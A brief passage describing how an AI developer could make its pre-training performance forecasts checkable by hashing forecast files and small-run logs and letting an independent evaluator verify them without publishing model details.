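For its next large model, a developer could make most of the claim checkable by using hashes and an evaluator. Before training the model, it would hash a file containing all its forecasts and also hash the logs of the small runs. Afterwards it would publish the forecasts and show the logs only to the evaluator, who could confirm that the logs hadn't changed, repeat the fit and check when the large run began. The developer would not have to publish its model sizes, data or settings.
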